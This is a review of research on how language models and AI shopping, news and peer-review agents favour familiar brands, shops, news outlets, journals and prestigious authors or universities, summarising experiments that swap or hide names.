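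Post-training, the further training that turns a base model into an assistant, can change the model's preferences considerably. Khan and colleagues compared two models built from Llama-3.1-8B. One was Meta's own assistant, and the other had been trained on the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model. The spread in preferences across news outlets was 19.01 for Meta's assistant and 4.14 for the other model. Across research venues, Meta's assistant had the smaller spread, at 6.92 compared with 10.80. Post-training can therefore make a model more even-handed about news outlets and less so about research venues, rather than simply strengthening or weakening whatever the base model learned.

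### How rewarding better products can favor a name

Song and colleagues showed one way that post-training can create a preference from nothing. They used direct preference optimization (DPO), a common method that trains a model on pairs of answers, one marked as better. For each pair, the method compares the model in training with a frozen copy of the model as it was at the start:

m = log(p_better / p0_better) − log(p_worse / p0_worse)

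loss = log(1 + e^(−0.1·m)).

Here p is the probability the model now gives an answer, and p0 is the probability the frozen copy gives it. Training lowers the loss by making the better answer more likely relative to the worse one. The formula does not include why an answer was better, so training can also raise the probability of anything that tends to accompany better answers.

The researchers invented three pairs of shop names, including Kelto and Varnis, that could not have appeared in any model's earlier training data. They took real product listings, removed all mention of their sources, and assembled 5,000 pairs in which the correct choice always met exactly one more of the user's requirements than the other product. They then labeled the products with the invented names and trained separate copies of three models on different versions of the data. Kelto's name was on the better product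 in 50% of pairs in one version, 80% in another, and 20% in the third. The listings and correct answers were the same in every version, and each pair appeared in both orders.

After training, the models chose between new products that met the requirements equally well. Each product appeared under both names and in both positions, so the name carried no information about which to pick. Averaged over the three pairs of shops, the results were:

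| Share of training pairs in which the shop had the better product | How often models chose it between equal products |
|---|---|
| 50% | about 50% |
| 80% | 70.1% to 75.1% |
| 20% | 24.5% to 28.5% |

Before training, the figure was also about 50%. The ranges cover the three models, which came from different developers and behaved much alike.

The training never rewarded the choice of a shop. A model that checked every requirement would have been right every time, while one that followed the name would have been right in 80% of cases. The models learned to use the name anyway, perhaps because using one word is easier than comparing two descriptions, and they kept using it when it no longer helped. Balanced training also brought the models' existing preference for Amazon close to zero.

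Real training data could contain the same kind of association. In their live searches, Song and colleagues compared each source's preference score with the average share of requirements that its items met. Among the 20 most frequent sources for each model, the correlation was 0.78 for shopping, 0.60 for accommodation and 0.68 for academic papers. Such a correlation would be expected if the models had learned the shortcut, but it comes from search results, not from training data. No one outside the companies that hold the preference data for commercial models knows how often a given shop appears with the better answer.

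Preferences can also shift when brands are almost absent from the preference data. *How Language Models Learn Taste* follows three open models through each stage of training, in 26 categories where language models tend to name one brand but pick another. Given a list containing both, the three models became 11 to 24 percentage points more likely to choose the usual pick over the usual named brand after DPO. Yet in a search of 260,000 training pairs for one of the models, the better answer named the usual pick only three times and the worse answer once. The same model showed a similar shift outside brands: when asked to choose a sauce, it gave pesto a probability of 5% as a base model and 67% after DPO.

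The models' picks mostly shifted from market leaders such as Nike to specialists such as Brooks. Post-training can therefore replace a preference for the most famous brand with a preference for another brand the model knows. All three models come from one laboratory, and in one of them the change appeared at a later stage when the model wrote its answers freely.

One possible source is the model that judges which answers are better during training. For Tulu 3, that model was GPT-4o, and DPO moved Tulu's choices 8 points toward the brands that GPT-4o recommends (90% interval 2 to 14 points). Bias could also enter through a reward model, which scores answers during training. Developers usually build reward models from pretrained language models, and *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) traced biases in the values that reward models favor back to those pretrained models.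 The study did not test brands, so it is plausible but unproven that a judging model passes on its brand preferences.

### Filling in what a listing leaves out

What a model learned in training affects a choice most easily when the listing leaves out information. For example, an agent may guess a missing price from the shop's name. The guess can be sensible, since some shops do charge less, but the item may be an exception to the shop's usual pricing.

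When Song and colleagues added the same acceptable price to matched listings from a preferred and an avoided shop, the size of the effect varied greatly between the five models:

| Model | Chose the preferred shop, original listings | Chose it with the same price on both | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu-3-8B | 87.6% | 59.3% | −28.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.9% | 66.2% | −17.7 |
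| Llama-4-Maverick | 95.7% | 88.6% | −7.1 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 68.8% | 64.9% | −3.9 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 96.4% | 93.6% | −2.8 |

If 50% counts as no preference, the added price removed about three quarters of the preference in Tulu-3-8B, half in Llama-3.1-8B, and only 6% in Qwen3.5-27B. The two models that changed most are the smallest of the four whose sizes are public, but five models are too few to establish a pattern.

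Part of the drop may have had little to do with price, because adding the same line to both listings makes them more alike. However, telling the models that the shop they avoided was usually cheap also reduced the preference in all five, which favors the price explanation.

Monaco and colleagues found that models sometimes put brands they already know into their first search query, before seeing any listings. The agent may then never read the listings that could correct its assumptions.

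## Shopping and product recommendations

A brand's name can affect a purchase at two stages. The model must first retrieve the brand, from memory or through a search, and then choose it over the other options. Popularity seems to matter mostly at the first stage. At the second, a familiar brand has an advantage over an unfamiliar one, but further fame adds little. The studies differ on how easily a better product overcomes this advantage.

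### Which brands get mentioned

In October 2026, Monaco and colleagues collected 19,200 answers from GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Perplexity's Sonar. They based 80 questions about insurance, travel, fashion and beauty, and sport on search terms that people in Italy use. The questions, such as which motorbike insurance to choose, didn't name any brands. They asked each question ten times in each condition, with web search on and off, and with and without a description of the buyer.

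The engines mentioned 1,176 brands often enough to analyze. Brands in the most popular fifth, judged by Google searches for their names, appeared in 1.2% to 5.3% of answers, depending on the engine, while those in the least popular fifth appeared in fewer than 1%. The percentages are low because they include answers about products a brand doesn't make. The engines mentioned and cited (listed the official site as a source) brands in the most popular fifth 1.4 to 2.8 times as often as the average brand in the same sector. Mentions rose with popularity in 23 of the 24 combinations of engine, sector and search setting. Citations followed popularity less consistently, with a reliable link in 8 of 12 combinations.

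These figures compare only brands that at least one engine mentioned five times or more. They don't show how many popular brands the engines never mention, and Malthouse and colleagues found that models leave out many large ones. Popular brands may also make better products, so the audit alone can't separate the effect of brand familiarity from the effect of product quality.

On average, live web search did not reduce the advantage of better-known brands, even though it let the model draw on more than its training data. A brand with ten times as many Google searches as another got 0.87 more mentions per hundred answers with web search off and 0.89 more with it on.

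That average combines increases and decreases. Without web search, Perplexity almost never named an insurer. With search, it did, and it named popular insurers most often, so a tenfold rise in popularity added 0.97 mentions per hundred answers, up from 0.06. In sport, search reduced Perplexity's gain from 0.79 to 0.45. Gemini searched in only 44% of the calls where it could. Its gain was 0.95 when it searched and 1.34 with search off, but Gemini determined which questions it searched for, so the two sets of questions may not be comparable.

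Popular brands can keep their advantage because the model searches for them by name. In travel, GPT's first query, written before it had seen any results, named 45% of the most popular brands that it went on to mention, compared with 7% of the least popular. In insurance, the figures were 8% and 1%.

Memory is only part of the explanation. When two answers to the same question came from similar search queries, they tended to name the same brands, which would be unexpected if the names came from memory alone. More than 95% of the brands that GPT and Perplexity mentioned with search on appeared in at least one of the pages returned. Those pages may discuss popular brands more than lesser-known ones.

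Retrieval can rank a known brand low even when the model prefers it. Chu and Hou built a simple retrieval program that ordered ten skincare products by how closely their descriptions matched the shopper's request. The one real brand came 8.5th on average. The model could recommend only products the program passed to it. It never recommended the real brand when it received the top five, but always did when it received all ten. Commercial search engines use many signals besides similar wording, so this result is weak evidence of where a known brand would rank in them.

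Describing the buyer weakened the link between a brand's popularity and how often the model mentioned it. Monaco and colleagues began some questions with three sentences about the user, for example a parent of young children who had just taken up sport and wanted to spend as little as possible. Without a description, a brand ten times as popular as another got 0.98 more mentions per hundred answers. With the three types of description, the difference was 0.80, 0.85 and 0.89, though 0.89 was not reliably lower than 0.98. A budget or a level of experience gives the model other criteria for choosing brands, so it is less likely to list the best-known ones.

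The effect of the descriptions varied. In sport, the description of a thrifty parent reduced GPT's figure from 1.64 to 1.04. In insurance, describing the buyer as happy to pay more for quality raised GPT's figure from 0.91 to 1.59 but lowered Gemini's from 3.56 to 2.22.

### Where a brand comes from

Models also favor brands from particular countries. Rienecker and colleagues asked Gemini, GPT and DeepSeek more than 2,000 questions on ten topics, including hotel chains, electric cars and running shoes, and extracted the top five recommendations from each answer. Gemini and GPT, both developed in the United States, strongly favored American brands and places. DeepSeek, developed in China, was more balanced but still had geographic preferences. When asked which airlines were best known for punctuality, GPT-4o listed Delta, Alaska and Hawaiian ahead of two Japanese carriers.

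The preference persisted across questions written for different kinds of buyer, such as bargain hunters and people concerned about the environment. This is compatible with Monaco and colleagues' finding that popularity bias was weaker when they described the buyer. For example, a tight budget might move a recommendation from Nike to a cheaper, less popular American brand.

The models were recommending freely rather than choosing between equal products, so the American lead could partly reflect quality or availability. Part of it may also come from models assuming that someone who writes in English lives in the United States, where American brands are easier to buy. *Your LLM Has a Passport* (Betello and colleagues, 2026), an audit that Monaco and colleagues cite, supports this possibility. Open-weight models from the United States, Europe and China tended to rank brands from their own region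 higher, but stating the user's location could change the rankings.

### One page under different names

To isolate the effect of the name, Monaco and colleagues ran the page-ranking experiment, with 38,400 rankings by four models. The true brand and product names placed a page 0.44 positions higher than invented ones, with a 95% interval from 0.23 to 0.69. The gain was positive in every model, from 0.24 for DeepSeek to 0.57 for GPT. It also varied by sector:

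| Sector | Gain from the true names over invented ones | Part due to the product's name | Gain from a less known real brand over an invented one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion and beauty | 0.68 | 0.39 | 0.11 |
| Insurance | 0.56 | 0.06 | 0.32 |
| Travel | 0.27 | 0.02 | 0.18 |
| Sport | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.17 |
| All | 0.44 | 0.14 | 0.19 |

In fashion and beauty, more than half the gain came from the name of the product, while in insurance nearly all of it came from the company, possibly because people often discuss perfumes and serums by name online but seldom do so with insurance policies. Each sector had only six questions, so these differences are rough. The gain was also concentrated in some pages. With the original text, the pages from Montblanc, Allianz Direct and the tour operator Veratour each gained more than 1.3 positions. Leaving out any one question kept the average gain between 0.39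 and 0.49, so no single question produced the overall result.

The last column compares an invented name with a real one that few people search for. For running shoes, the page came from ASICS, and the experiment also presented it as a page from Nike, the less popular Mizuno or the invented Kervino. Across all the questions, the page ranked 0.19 positions higher under the less popular real brand than under the invented one (interval 0.11 to 0.30).

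The more popular brand then added only 0.05, which was not distinguishable from zero, although it typically had more than 200 times as many Google searches as the less popular one. Search counts are an imperfect measure of what a model knows, but on the 14 questions where the models rated the more popular brand as better known than the page's true brand, its advantage over the less popular one was 0.15, also not distinguishable from zero. The interval for all 24 questions extends to 0.22, so a modest benefit from greater fame remains possible.

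Popular brands appeared much more often in the audit, but in the experiment popularity gave no clear advantage when the page was the same. Popularity may help a brand reach the list without making it more likely to be chosen from that list. Popular brands may also appear more often because their products or pages are better, since the experiment held both constant.

Rewriting the page had almost no effect on its position. Marketers now sell *generative engine optimization*, which means writing pages so that AI systems are more likely to select them. Monaco and colleagues tested three rewrites that kept every fact. One moved the decisive information to the top and added headings and lists, one made the prose more fluent, and one made it sound more authoritative. The average gain was 0.02 positions, and the interval excludes a gain above 0.05. The models were given all five pages, so the experiment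 doesn't show whether a rewrite helps a search engine find the page.

### How little a rival needs

Chu and Hou found the strongest preference for known brands. In all 670 trials, the models chose the real skincare brand (CeraVe, Paula's Choice or EltaMD) over nine invented brands with identical specifications. The models were GPT-4o mini, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 3 Flash, and the result was the same in English and Chinese. Anker charging cables and Duracell batteries also won every valid trial, so the effect isn't limited to skincare, where buyers find quality hard to judge.

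All the rivals in these trials were invented, so the model knew only one name out of ten, whereas most real shoppers choose among several brands that the model knows. The products were also identical apart from their names and brief neutral descriptions, so the model had little else to base a choice on. In the ranking experiment, the five pages differed in content and four of them always carried real brands, which helps explain why the name moved a page by less than half a position.

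The real brand lost its advantage quickly once the products differed. In head-to-head comparisons where it had the worse specifications, the models chose it only 3% of the time. Chu and Hou then improved the invented product one feature at a time:

| Improvement to the invented product | Wins with no improvement | Wins with the smallest improvement tested | Improvement needed to win half the time |
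|---|---|---|---|
| Rating | 6.0% | 64.3% | 0.075 stars |
| Price | 3.6% | 66.8% | 7.3% lower |
| Number of reviews | 4.2% | 79.7% | 1.6 times as many |

These figures pool three models, and only two of them usually chose the invented brand over a famous one when its rating was 0.1 stars higher. The invented brand won 92% of the time with GPT-4o mini and 83% with Gemini, but 22% with Claude. Larger rating advantages never raised its win rate with Claude above 42.5%.

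The extra rating an invented brand needed also varied with the real brand it competed against. An invented battery needed about 0.07 more stars to match Duracell, while an invented cable needed 0.13 more to match Anker. Chu and Hou argue that a uniform penalty on unfamiliar names would have produced the same threshold for both. The categories differ in other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive.

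The estimate that brand explains just 1.2% of the variation in rankings also needs careful interpretation, because that share depends on how widely the experiment varied everything else, and the products ranged from very good to very bad specifications. With very good specifications, both real and invented brands ranked first, and with very bad ones, both came near the bottom. With middling specifications, the real brand ranked 1.5 on average and the invented one 5.6, so in that range the name made a difference of about four places out of ten. If most products a shopper seriously considers are similar in quality, brand will matter more to the choice than the 1.2% figure implies.

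### What a seller's claim is worth

Marketing claims can also help an unknown brand beat a known one. Chu and Hou kept the specifications identical and added a line saying that dermatologists had helped develop the invented product and that a clinical trial, which did not exist, had shown it to work. The invented brand then won 73% of the time, compared with about 4% without the claim. Claims of popularity and user satisfaction raised its win rate to 51%, while warnings of limited stock raised it to only 12%. Chu and Hou estimate that the clinical claim had the same effect as a 15.3% price cut, about twice the 7.3% cut that brought the invented brand level with the known one.

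The rewrites that gained nothing could change only how a page expressed its facts, while the clinical claim added a new one. An authoritative tone seems to matter much less than a statement that the model takes as evidence. There are also limits to what a model accepts. When the claim also included a partnership with a Stanford laboratory, an industry award and near-unanimous endorsement by dermatologists, its success rate rose to 92.5% with GPT-4o mini but fell to 8.8% with Claude.

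When one of nine invented brands cited a trial, the real brand's share of recommendations fell from 100% to 19.8%. Its share recovered as more invented brands made the same claim, reaching 55.0% with three, 75.4% with six, and 93.8% with all nine. The claims no longer distinguished the products, so the models went back to favoring the known name.

Buecheler and colleagues found that the price premium a claim can offset varies greatly between models. On headphones, the words "Recommended by audio experts" offset a premium of 19.8% with GPT-4o, 8.4% with GPT-4o mini and 1.6% with Claude Sonnet. On a coffee machine, the same words offset only 1.9% with GPT-4o, while an endorsement from relevant experts offset 21.6%. GPT-4o was responding to whether the expertise fitted the product as well as to the endorsement itself.

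Some of the variation comes from differences in the models' price sensitivity. When two products were identical and one cost 10% more, GPT-4o chose the more expensive one 1% of the time and GPT-4o mini 35% of the time. An average over three models, such as the 7.3% discount, can't be applied to a fourth without checking that model's price sensitivity.

### Shops and booking sites

Song and colleagues studied the sites that list products, whereas the names discussed so far mostly belong to the companies that make them. Their agents handled 1,500 shopping requests and 786 hotel requests with live web search. The agents could select any number of results as suitable but couldn't open the pages behind them.

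The table shows the range of preference scores across twelve models, in percentage points relative to an average site.

| Site | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|
| *Shopping* | | |
| Walmart | +11 | +25 |
| Amazon | −6 | +27 |
| Target | 0 | +12 |
| eBay | −18 | +23 |
| Etsy | −14 | +8 |
| Facebook | −37 | −13 |
| *Hotels* | | |
| Booking.com | +6 | +21 |
| Tripadvisor | −14 | +5 |
| Expedia | −21 | −3 |
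| Facebook | −52 | −19 |

All twelve models reliably preferred Walmart, but only two preferred Target, another large general retailer. The models usually agreed on the direction of a preference, except for Amazon and eBay, which GPT-5.4-nano avoided and other models favored.

Of the twenty sites that appeared most often in shopping results, models most consistently avoided YouTube, Facebook, Pinterest, Reddit and Instagram, which each scored −12 or lower with every model. These sites are not rival shops, and their posts often offer nothing for sale, which affects how to interpret every comparison between preferred and avoided sources in shopping.

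In the replayed searches, hiding the sites' names narrowed the gap between preferred and avoided sources, so the names themselves had an effect. Swapping the web addresses of two equally suitable items shows how large that effect can be. In shopping, models chose the item with the preferred address more often by 19.2 to 64.7 percentage points, with a median across models of about 40 (70% of choices against 30%). For hotels, the range was 2.5 to 24.1 points and the median was about 11.5. The address may matter less for hotels because the listing describes the same hotel whichever site carries it.

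The size of a model's effect in shopping searches was a poor predictor of its size in hotel searches. GPT-5.4-nano had the smallest effect in shopping and the largest in hotels. Llama-4-Scout's effect was 48.8 points in shopping and 2.5 points in hotels.

Preferences between shops can be much weaker. Before their training experiment, Song and colleagues had three small models choose between equally suitable products from Amazon and from eBay, Etsy or AliExpress. The models chose Amazon between 53.7% and 62.7% of the time. One of them, Llama-3.1-8B, chose Amazon 54% to 57% of the time, but in the swap test it chose the preferred address 72% of the time. The tests differ in other ways, but the contrast suggests that some of the larger effect comes from comparing shops with sites that aren't shops.

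### When the preferred site has the worse item

The inversion rate shows whether a site's name can outweigh something the user asked for. The median of 68% when a preferred source had the worse item and an avoided source the better one, and 2% for the reverse, covered shopping, hotels and academic papers together. The results that Song and colleagues give for each model yield these medians for shopping and hotels:

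| Source of the worse item | Source of the better item | Shopping | Hotels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred | Avoided | 82.5% | 65% |
| Neutral | Avoided | 71% | 50% |
| Preferred | Neutral | 35% | 40.5% |
| Neutral | Neutral | 19.5% | 19% |
| Avoided | Preferred | 1% | 3.5% |

Avoidance affects agents' choices more than preference does. When a preferred shop offered a worse item than a neutral source, agents still chose the better item about two thirds of the time. When the better item came from an avoided source, they usually chose the worse one, even if it came from a neutral source. Rejecting the better item was probably sensible in some of these cases, since the most consistently avoided sources in shopping are social and video sites.

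This explanation is less complete for hotels. Agents again strongly avoided Facebook and Reddit, but they also tended to avoid several real booking sites. Expedia had a negative score with all twelve models, and Travelocity's scores ranged from −7 to −36. A user who wants a hotel with a pool and free parking could miss a suitable one because the agent avoids the booking site that lists it.

### Why better evidence wins in one study and loses in another

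In the skincare experiment, a slightly better rating was usually enough for the agent to choose an unknown brand over a famous one. In the live searches, an item that met an additional requirement often lost to one from a preferred site. These results differ less than they appear to, because Chu and Hou compared a known name with an unknown one, while the 68% from Song and colleagues compares a name the agent favors with one it avoids. Their nearest equivalent to the skincare trials is a preferred source against a neutral one, where the inversion rate in shopping was 35%, compared with 19.5% when both sources were neutral. In that comparison, the preferred name made a mistake more likely but did not usually win. The match is rough, since a neutral source may be well known, as Target is.

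The evidence was also easier to use in the skincare trials than in the live searches. The skincare trials gave figures in the same format for every product, while in the live searches the additional requirement might be a phrase that appeared in only one of the two excerpts. Even between neutral sources, the better item lost 19.5% of the time. An agent that doesn't notice that an item is better can't weigh that advantage against the shop's name.

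An agent may also infer more about an offer from a shop's name than from a maker's name. The shop's name suggests the item's price, whether it is in stock and whether the page sells anything at all, which the excerpts often omit. Adding the same price to both items showed that missing prices explain much of the preference in some models and very little in others. But a test closer to Chu and Hou's would have given the avoided shop a lower price.

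The choice of models may explain some of the remaining difference. The two studies share no models, and results vary widely within each. In the skincare trials, a better rating alone usually didn't change Claude's choice, but it usually changed the other two models' choices. In the live shopping searches, the inversion rate for a preferred source against an avoided one was 54% for GPT-5.4-nano and 92% for GPT-5.6-Luna, two models from the same company. To separate these explanations, a study would need to give the same models the same products, once with figures in a fixed format and once as ordinary web excerpts, and vary the maker's name and the shop's name independently.

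## News outlets, journals and authors

An agent shopping for headphones can compare prices and star ratings, but news stories and research papers rarely come with such figures. An agent usually can't check the facts in them either, so the name of the outlet, journal or author may be the main outside evidence it has. Outlet names strongly influence which news stories models choose. Author and university names usually have a smaller effect on AI reviews of research papers, and two experiments found no reliable effect.

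### The same story under different outlets

Khan and colleagues tested twelve models from six providers, including GPT-4.1-Mini, Phi-4 and several versions of Llama and Qwen. For the paired news comparisons, they had a language model write 25 pairs of short stories, then attached the names of different outlets to them. One set had about 20 outlets each from the American left, center and right, and another had 20 each from the United States, Europe and China.

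Models with strong preferences largely favored the same outlets. Khan and colleagues suggest that this is because the models' training data share a large amount of web text. If so, a reader who switches from one assistant to another may still get news from much the same outlets.

### Exchanging the labels on real news

Khan and colleagues tested how agents choose between real articles using AllSides, a website that collects coverage of the same event from outlets on the left, center and right. For each of 3,855 events, the agent received one article from each group, chose one and explained why. In separate runs, the researchers hid the outlets' names, showed them, or showed them with an instruction not to favor any outlet. In three further runs, they swapped names between political groups, for example by putting left-leaning outlets' names on right-leaning outlets' articles and vice versa.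 They also varied the order of the three articles.

An agent that usually picks the left-leaning outlet's article may be responding to the article's politics or to the outlet's name. These two explanations predict the same choice when the articles carry their true outlet names, but different choices when the left and right names are swapped. An agent that favors left-leaning text will keep choosing the same article, while one that favors the outlet will switch to the right-leaning article, which now carries that outlet's name.

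Most of the models chose largely by outlet name. They selected right-leaning stories that carried the names of left-leaning or centrist outlets, and telling them not to favor any outlet did little to change their choices. The smaller models chose more evenly among the three groups. A researcher who counted choices only under the true names could mistake a preference for certain outlets for a preference for left-leaning arguments. But Khan and colleagues describe the names as adding to a skew against right-leaning stories, so the text seems to matter too.

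Exchanging outlet names separates the effect of the name from the effect of the text, but it can't separate the effect of an outlet's politics from that of its reputation for accuracy. A model may favor Reuters over Breitbart News because it associates Reuters with careful reporting, Breitbart with partisanship, or both. Comparing outlets that share a political leaning but differ in their record of accuracy would help distinguish these explanations.

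### Names that suit the subject

For research papers, Khan and colleagues used 50 journals and conferences, ten from each of five fields. The models took the subject into account when they recommended papers for a seminar. They chose the *New England Journal of Medicine* far more often for health papers than for computer vision papers, and they favored the leading computational linguistics conference for papers on language and the leading computer vision conference for papers on images. Their choice of shop also depended on the product, with Best Buy chosen 51% of the time for groceries and 97% for electronics. Subject mattered less for news outlets, perhaps because most of them cover many subjects.

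Some choices fit this pattern poorly. *Nature Human Behaviour* ranked high in every field, including those it seldom covers. *Symmetry*, a physics and mathematics journal, ranked above a specialist workshop on machine translation for papers in computational linguistics. Khan and colleagues suggest that the models may be responding to perceived prestige or may have limited information about some specialist venues. The second explanation would mean that the workshop ranked lower because it was unfamiliar, even though its subject is a better match.

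The researchers also replaced names with credentials, to see whether models preferred the stronger ones. For journals, they used Google Scholar's h5-index, the largest number h such that h articles from the past five years have at least h citations each. All the models favored journals with higher values. For news outlets, some models favored those with more social media followers, while others favored those with fewer. Models also often judged an outlet's prestige differently when its age was given as a founding year instead of a number of years.

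A follower count is weak evidence of accuracy, so a model could reasonably ignore it, but it is hard to see why a smaller following should count in an outlet's favor. The inconsistency over age is clearer evidence of a mistake, because the weight given to an outlet's age shouldn't depend on how the text expresses it. New outlets that list their credentials to make up for an unknown name can't assume that a model will interpret those credentials as a human reader would.

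### Agreement with expert ratings

Researchers can judge a model's preferences among news outlets by comparing them with professional ratings. In *Accuracy and Political Bias of News Source Credibility Ratings by Large Language Models*, Yang and Menczer (2025) had models score each source's credibility without seeing an article. Liao and Cao's image-reading model, as described earlier, ranked eight outlets in much the same order as Media Bias/Fact Check did.

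Agreement with expert ratings shows that a model has learned much about outlets' reputations, which could help it warn readers about known hoax sites. It is weaker evidence that the model can judge credibility for itself. The training text may include the experts' ratings or the press criticism they relied on, so the model may be repeating their judgments, including any mistakes. A high correlation is also easier to get across outlets as different as the *New York Times* and the *National Enquirer* than among several respectable newspapers.

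A correlation of rankings also doesn't show how much an outlet's reputation affects the model's choices. A model could rank every outlet as the experts do and still choose a poorly sourced story from a respected newspaper over a well-sourced one from an outlet it ranks lower. In Liao and Cao's model, the outlet's name affected the credibility score more than the article's sourcing did. Ratings of outlets in isolation may not predict which articles a model will choose, since Khan and colleagues found that models' stated preferences often differ from their choices. To find out whether reliance on outlets helps readers, researchers would need to check the accuracy of the articles that models select.

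### Websites in scholarly search

Song and colleagues cite work by Khan and colleagues and a 2025 study by Dai and colleagues as evidence that models favor some sources, but note that neither examined agents that search for and select items themselves. They had their own agents do this for 2,536 requests for research papers and scored the sites the same way as in shopping and hotel searches.

In scholarly search, preference was more common than avoidance. Among the twenty sites that appeared most often, models reliably preferred or avoided 17, and for 14 of these, most models with a clear tendency preferred the site. Avoidance was more common in shopping searches, at 6 of 8 such sites, and in hotel searches, at 6 of 7.

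Models differed in their preference for ScienceDirect, which hosts Elsevier's journals. The four Llama models gave it preference scores between −1 and +3, meaning they selected its items about as often as those of an average site. The other eight models gave it scores between +7 and +18. Across the four most common scholarly sites, scores ranged from −26 to +34.

Putting a preferred site's address on the same item made every model more likely to select it. Some of this effect may be reasonable, because a publisher's address suggests that the result is a research paper rather than a blog post or a course page, which the excerpt may not make clear. But a site like ScienceDirect hosts journals of very different quality, so its address is poor evidence that one paper is better than another.

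*Citing Less Critically* (2026) reports that models also tend to cite papers that are already popular. It examined citations in computer science and notes that the pattern may not hold elsewhere. Popular papers may be better or more relevant, so this tendency alone doesn't show that fame influences the choice. Experiments that change a paper's listed author but not its text test this better.

### Famous authors

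Human reviewers are known to favor famous authors. *Can AI Solve the Peer Review Crisis?* (Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which Huber and colleagues (2022) invited 3,300 researchers to review a finance paper by a Nobel laureate and a little-known junior colleague. When only the laureate's name appeared, 22.6% of the reviewers recommended rejection, compared with 48.2% when no name appeared and 65.4% when the junior author's name did.

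Pataranutaporn and colleagues ran a comparable test on models, using 330 economics papers, three from each of 110 journals. They presented each paper with no author name, under the names of ten leading economists, and under ten randomly generated names. GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemma 3 and Llama 3.3 rated the papers on a six-point scale from definite rejection to acceptance without changes.

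GPT-4o mini rated papers 0.39 points higher when they carried the name of a top male economist than when they were anonymous. That gap was larger than the one between its ratings of papers from the 25 highest-ranked journals and papers from journals ranked 51st to 75th. Gemma and Llama also gave higher ratings to papers under famous names, but Claude did not. The three models that favored famous economists favored the men more than the women.

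The random names made no detectable difference, so the advantage came from the particular names rather than from the presence of an author. The models may have been rewarding fame, or any name they recognized as an economist's. An earlier version of the study supports the first explanation, because the models rated papers under lesser-known economists' names lower than papers under prominent ones.

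A famous name affects a score only if the model already has information about that person, whereas achievements listed in the prompt can influence any model. Sajeva and Merialdo (2026) tested the two separately in *Robustness and authorship bias of large language models in scientific abstracts scoring*. They attached invented CVs to some abstracts and assigned the names of 100 well-known researchers in five fields to 1,000 others. Author information sometimes raised the scores and sometimes lowered them. It affected larger models more than smaller ones, and Sajeva and Merialdo suggest this may be because larger models have more information about authors.

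### Universities and track records

All four models in the economics experiment rated papers from MIT and Harvard higher than the same papers without an affiliation. In *When AI reviews science*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) also found that two AI reviewers favored prestigious institutions over unknown ones.

*Justice in Judgment* (Macharla Vasu, Sheth and colleagues, 2025) makes the most detailed comparison. The researchers had nine models rate 252 papers submitted to ICLR 2025, a machine-learning conference, half of which had been accepted and half rejected. Each paper appeared under eight highly ranked universities and eight lower-ranked ones, always with a single author, and the researchers compared the ratings in pairs.

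They measured each rating in two ways. The final rating is the whole number that the model writes. The expected rating takes into account the probability P(r) that the model gives to every possible rating r from 1 to 10:

expected rating = 1·P(1) + 2·P(2) + … + 10·P(10).

Suppose a model gives a 60% probability to a rating of 6 and 40% to a rating of 7. It writes 6, but its expected rating is 6.4. If switching to a less prestigious university changes the probabilities to 70% and 30%, the model still writes 6, but the expected rating drops to 6.3. The written ratings are the same even though the university had a small effect.

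The table shows how often each kind of university received the higher rating on the rejected papers. The remaining comparisons were ties.

| Model | Final rating: stronger university higher | Final rating: weaker university higher | Expected rating: stronger university higher | Expected rating: weaker university higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite | 26.9% | 7.6% | not measured | not measured |
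| QwQ 32B | 21.9% | 9.7% | 51.8% | 30.8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 15.6% | 6.9% | not measured | not measured |
| Ministral 8B | 5.8% | 1.8% | 67.1% | 29.1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 4.0% | 0.9% | 60.9% | 25.8% |

Every model favored the stronger universities, but most final ratings were the same. Macharla Vasu and colleagues interpret the larger gap in expected ratings as a hidden bias that later training has masked. A simpler explanation is that the final ratings are whole numbers, which are too coarse to show small changes. The percentages also count only how often one university did better, so a difference of 0.01 counts the same as a full point.

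Small changes matter most for papers near the acceptance threshold. QwQ 32B would have accepted 21.4% of the rejected papers when they were attributed to stronger universities and 17.5% when they were attributed to weaker ones. It would have rejected 3.2% of the accepted papers with the stronger affiliations and 7.9% with the weaker ones.

An author's publication record had a more consistent influence. In roughly 20% to 50% of comparisons, models rated an author with 100 papers in top venues above one with none, and they seldom did the reverse. The prompt stated the record, so this result shows how models use a credential rather than what they remember about a name.

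Some reviews mentioned the affiliation openly. One read, "The authors are from CMU [Carnegie Mellon University], so that's a good sign." Another raised a concern that an author at the University of Lagos might lack resources.

In *Prestige over merit*, Howell, Wang and colleagues (2025) found smaller effects with GPT-4o mini. They presented each of ten papers from the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* under 40 invented authors at four universities, and collected 402,500 responses from the model acting as both editor and reviewer. Replacing Harvard or Stanford with a less prestigious university in the same state lowered the editor's quality score by about 1.0% and the reviewer's by 0.6%. The reviewer's rejection rate rose from 6.7% to 7.2%, but the increase was barely significant and the evidence for it is fragile. All ten papers had already been published in a leading journal,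 so the effect on decisions might be larger for papers closer to rejection.

The researchers also had a related model, GPT-4.1-nano, write 8,000 CVs for the invented authors. It gave those at Harvard and Stanford more publications and citations and was far more likely to give them tenure, although tenure is actually more common at less research-intensive institutions. The model had therefore learned a partly wrong association with prestige. A different model did the reviewing, so the CVs don't prove that this association lowered the scores.

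Howell and colleagues argue that the penalty is a bias because the papers were identical, so the university's name carried no information about their quality. That is true within the experiment, where the researchers assigned universities at random, but the model had no information about the random assignment. A reviewer can't verify from a paper's text that its experiments were done carefully, and the university's record may offer some evidence of that. The experiment shows that the name changes the score, but whether the change is too large depends on how well affiliation predicts the quality of real submissions.

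### Experiments that found no effect

*Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (Alharbi, 2026) tested two open models on 165 papers submitted to ICLR 2026, after the models' training had ended. Each paper appeared with no author identity, under a highly ranked university, or under an invented institution. Qwen2.5-VL-72B gave average scores of 7.43, 7.44 and 7.38 out of ten in these three conditions, respectively, and Pixtral-Large gave 7.11, 7.13 and 7.08. The affiliation also did not affect how many deliberately inserted errors the models detected. This is direct evidence against a familiarity bias in these two models, because the invented institutions could not have been familiar to them.

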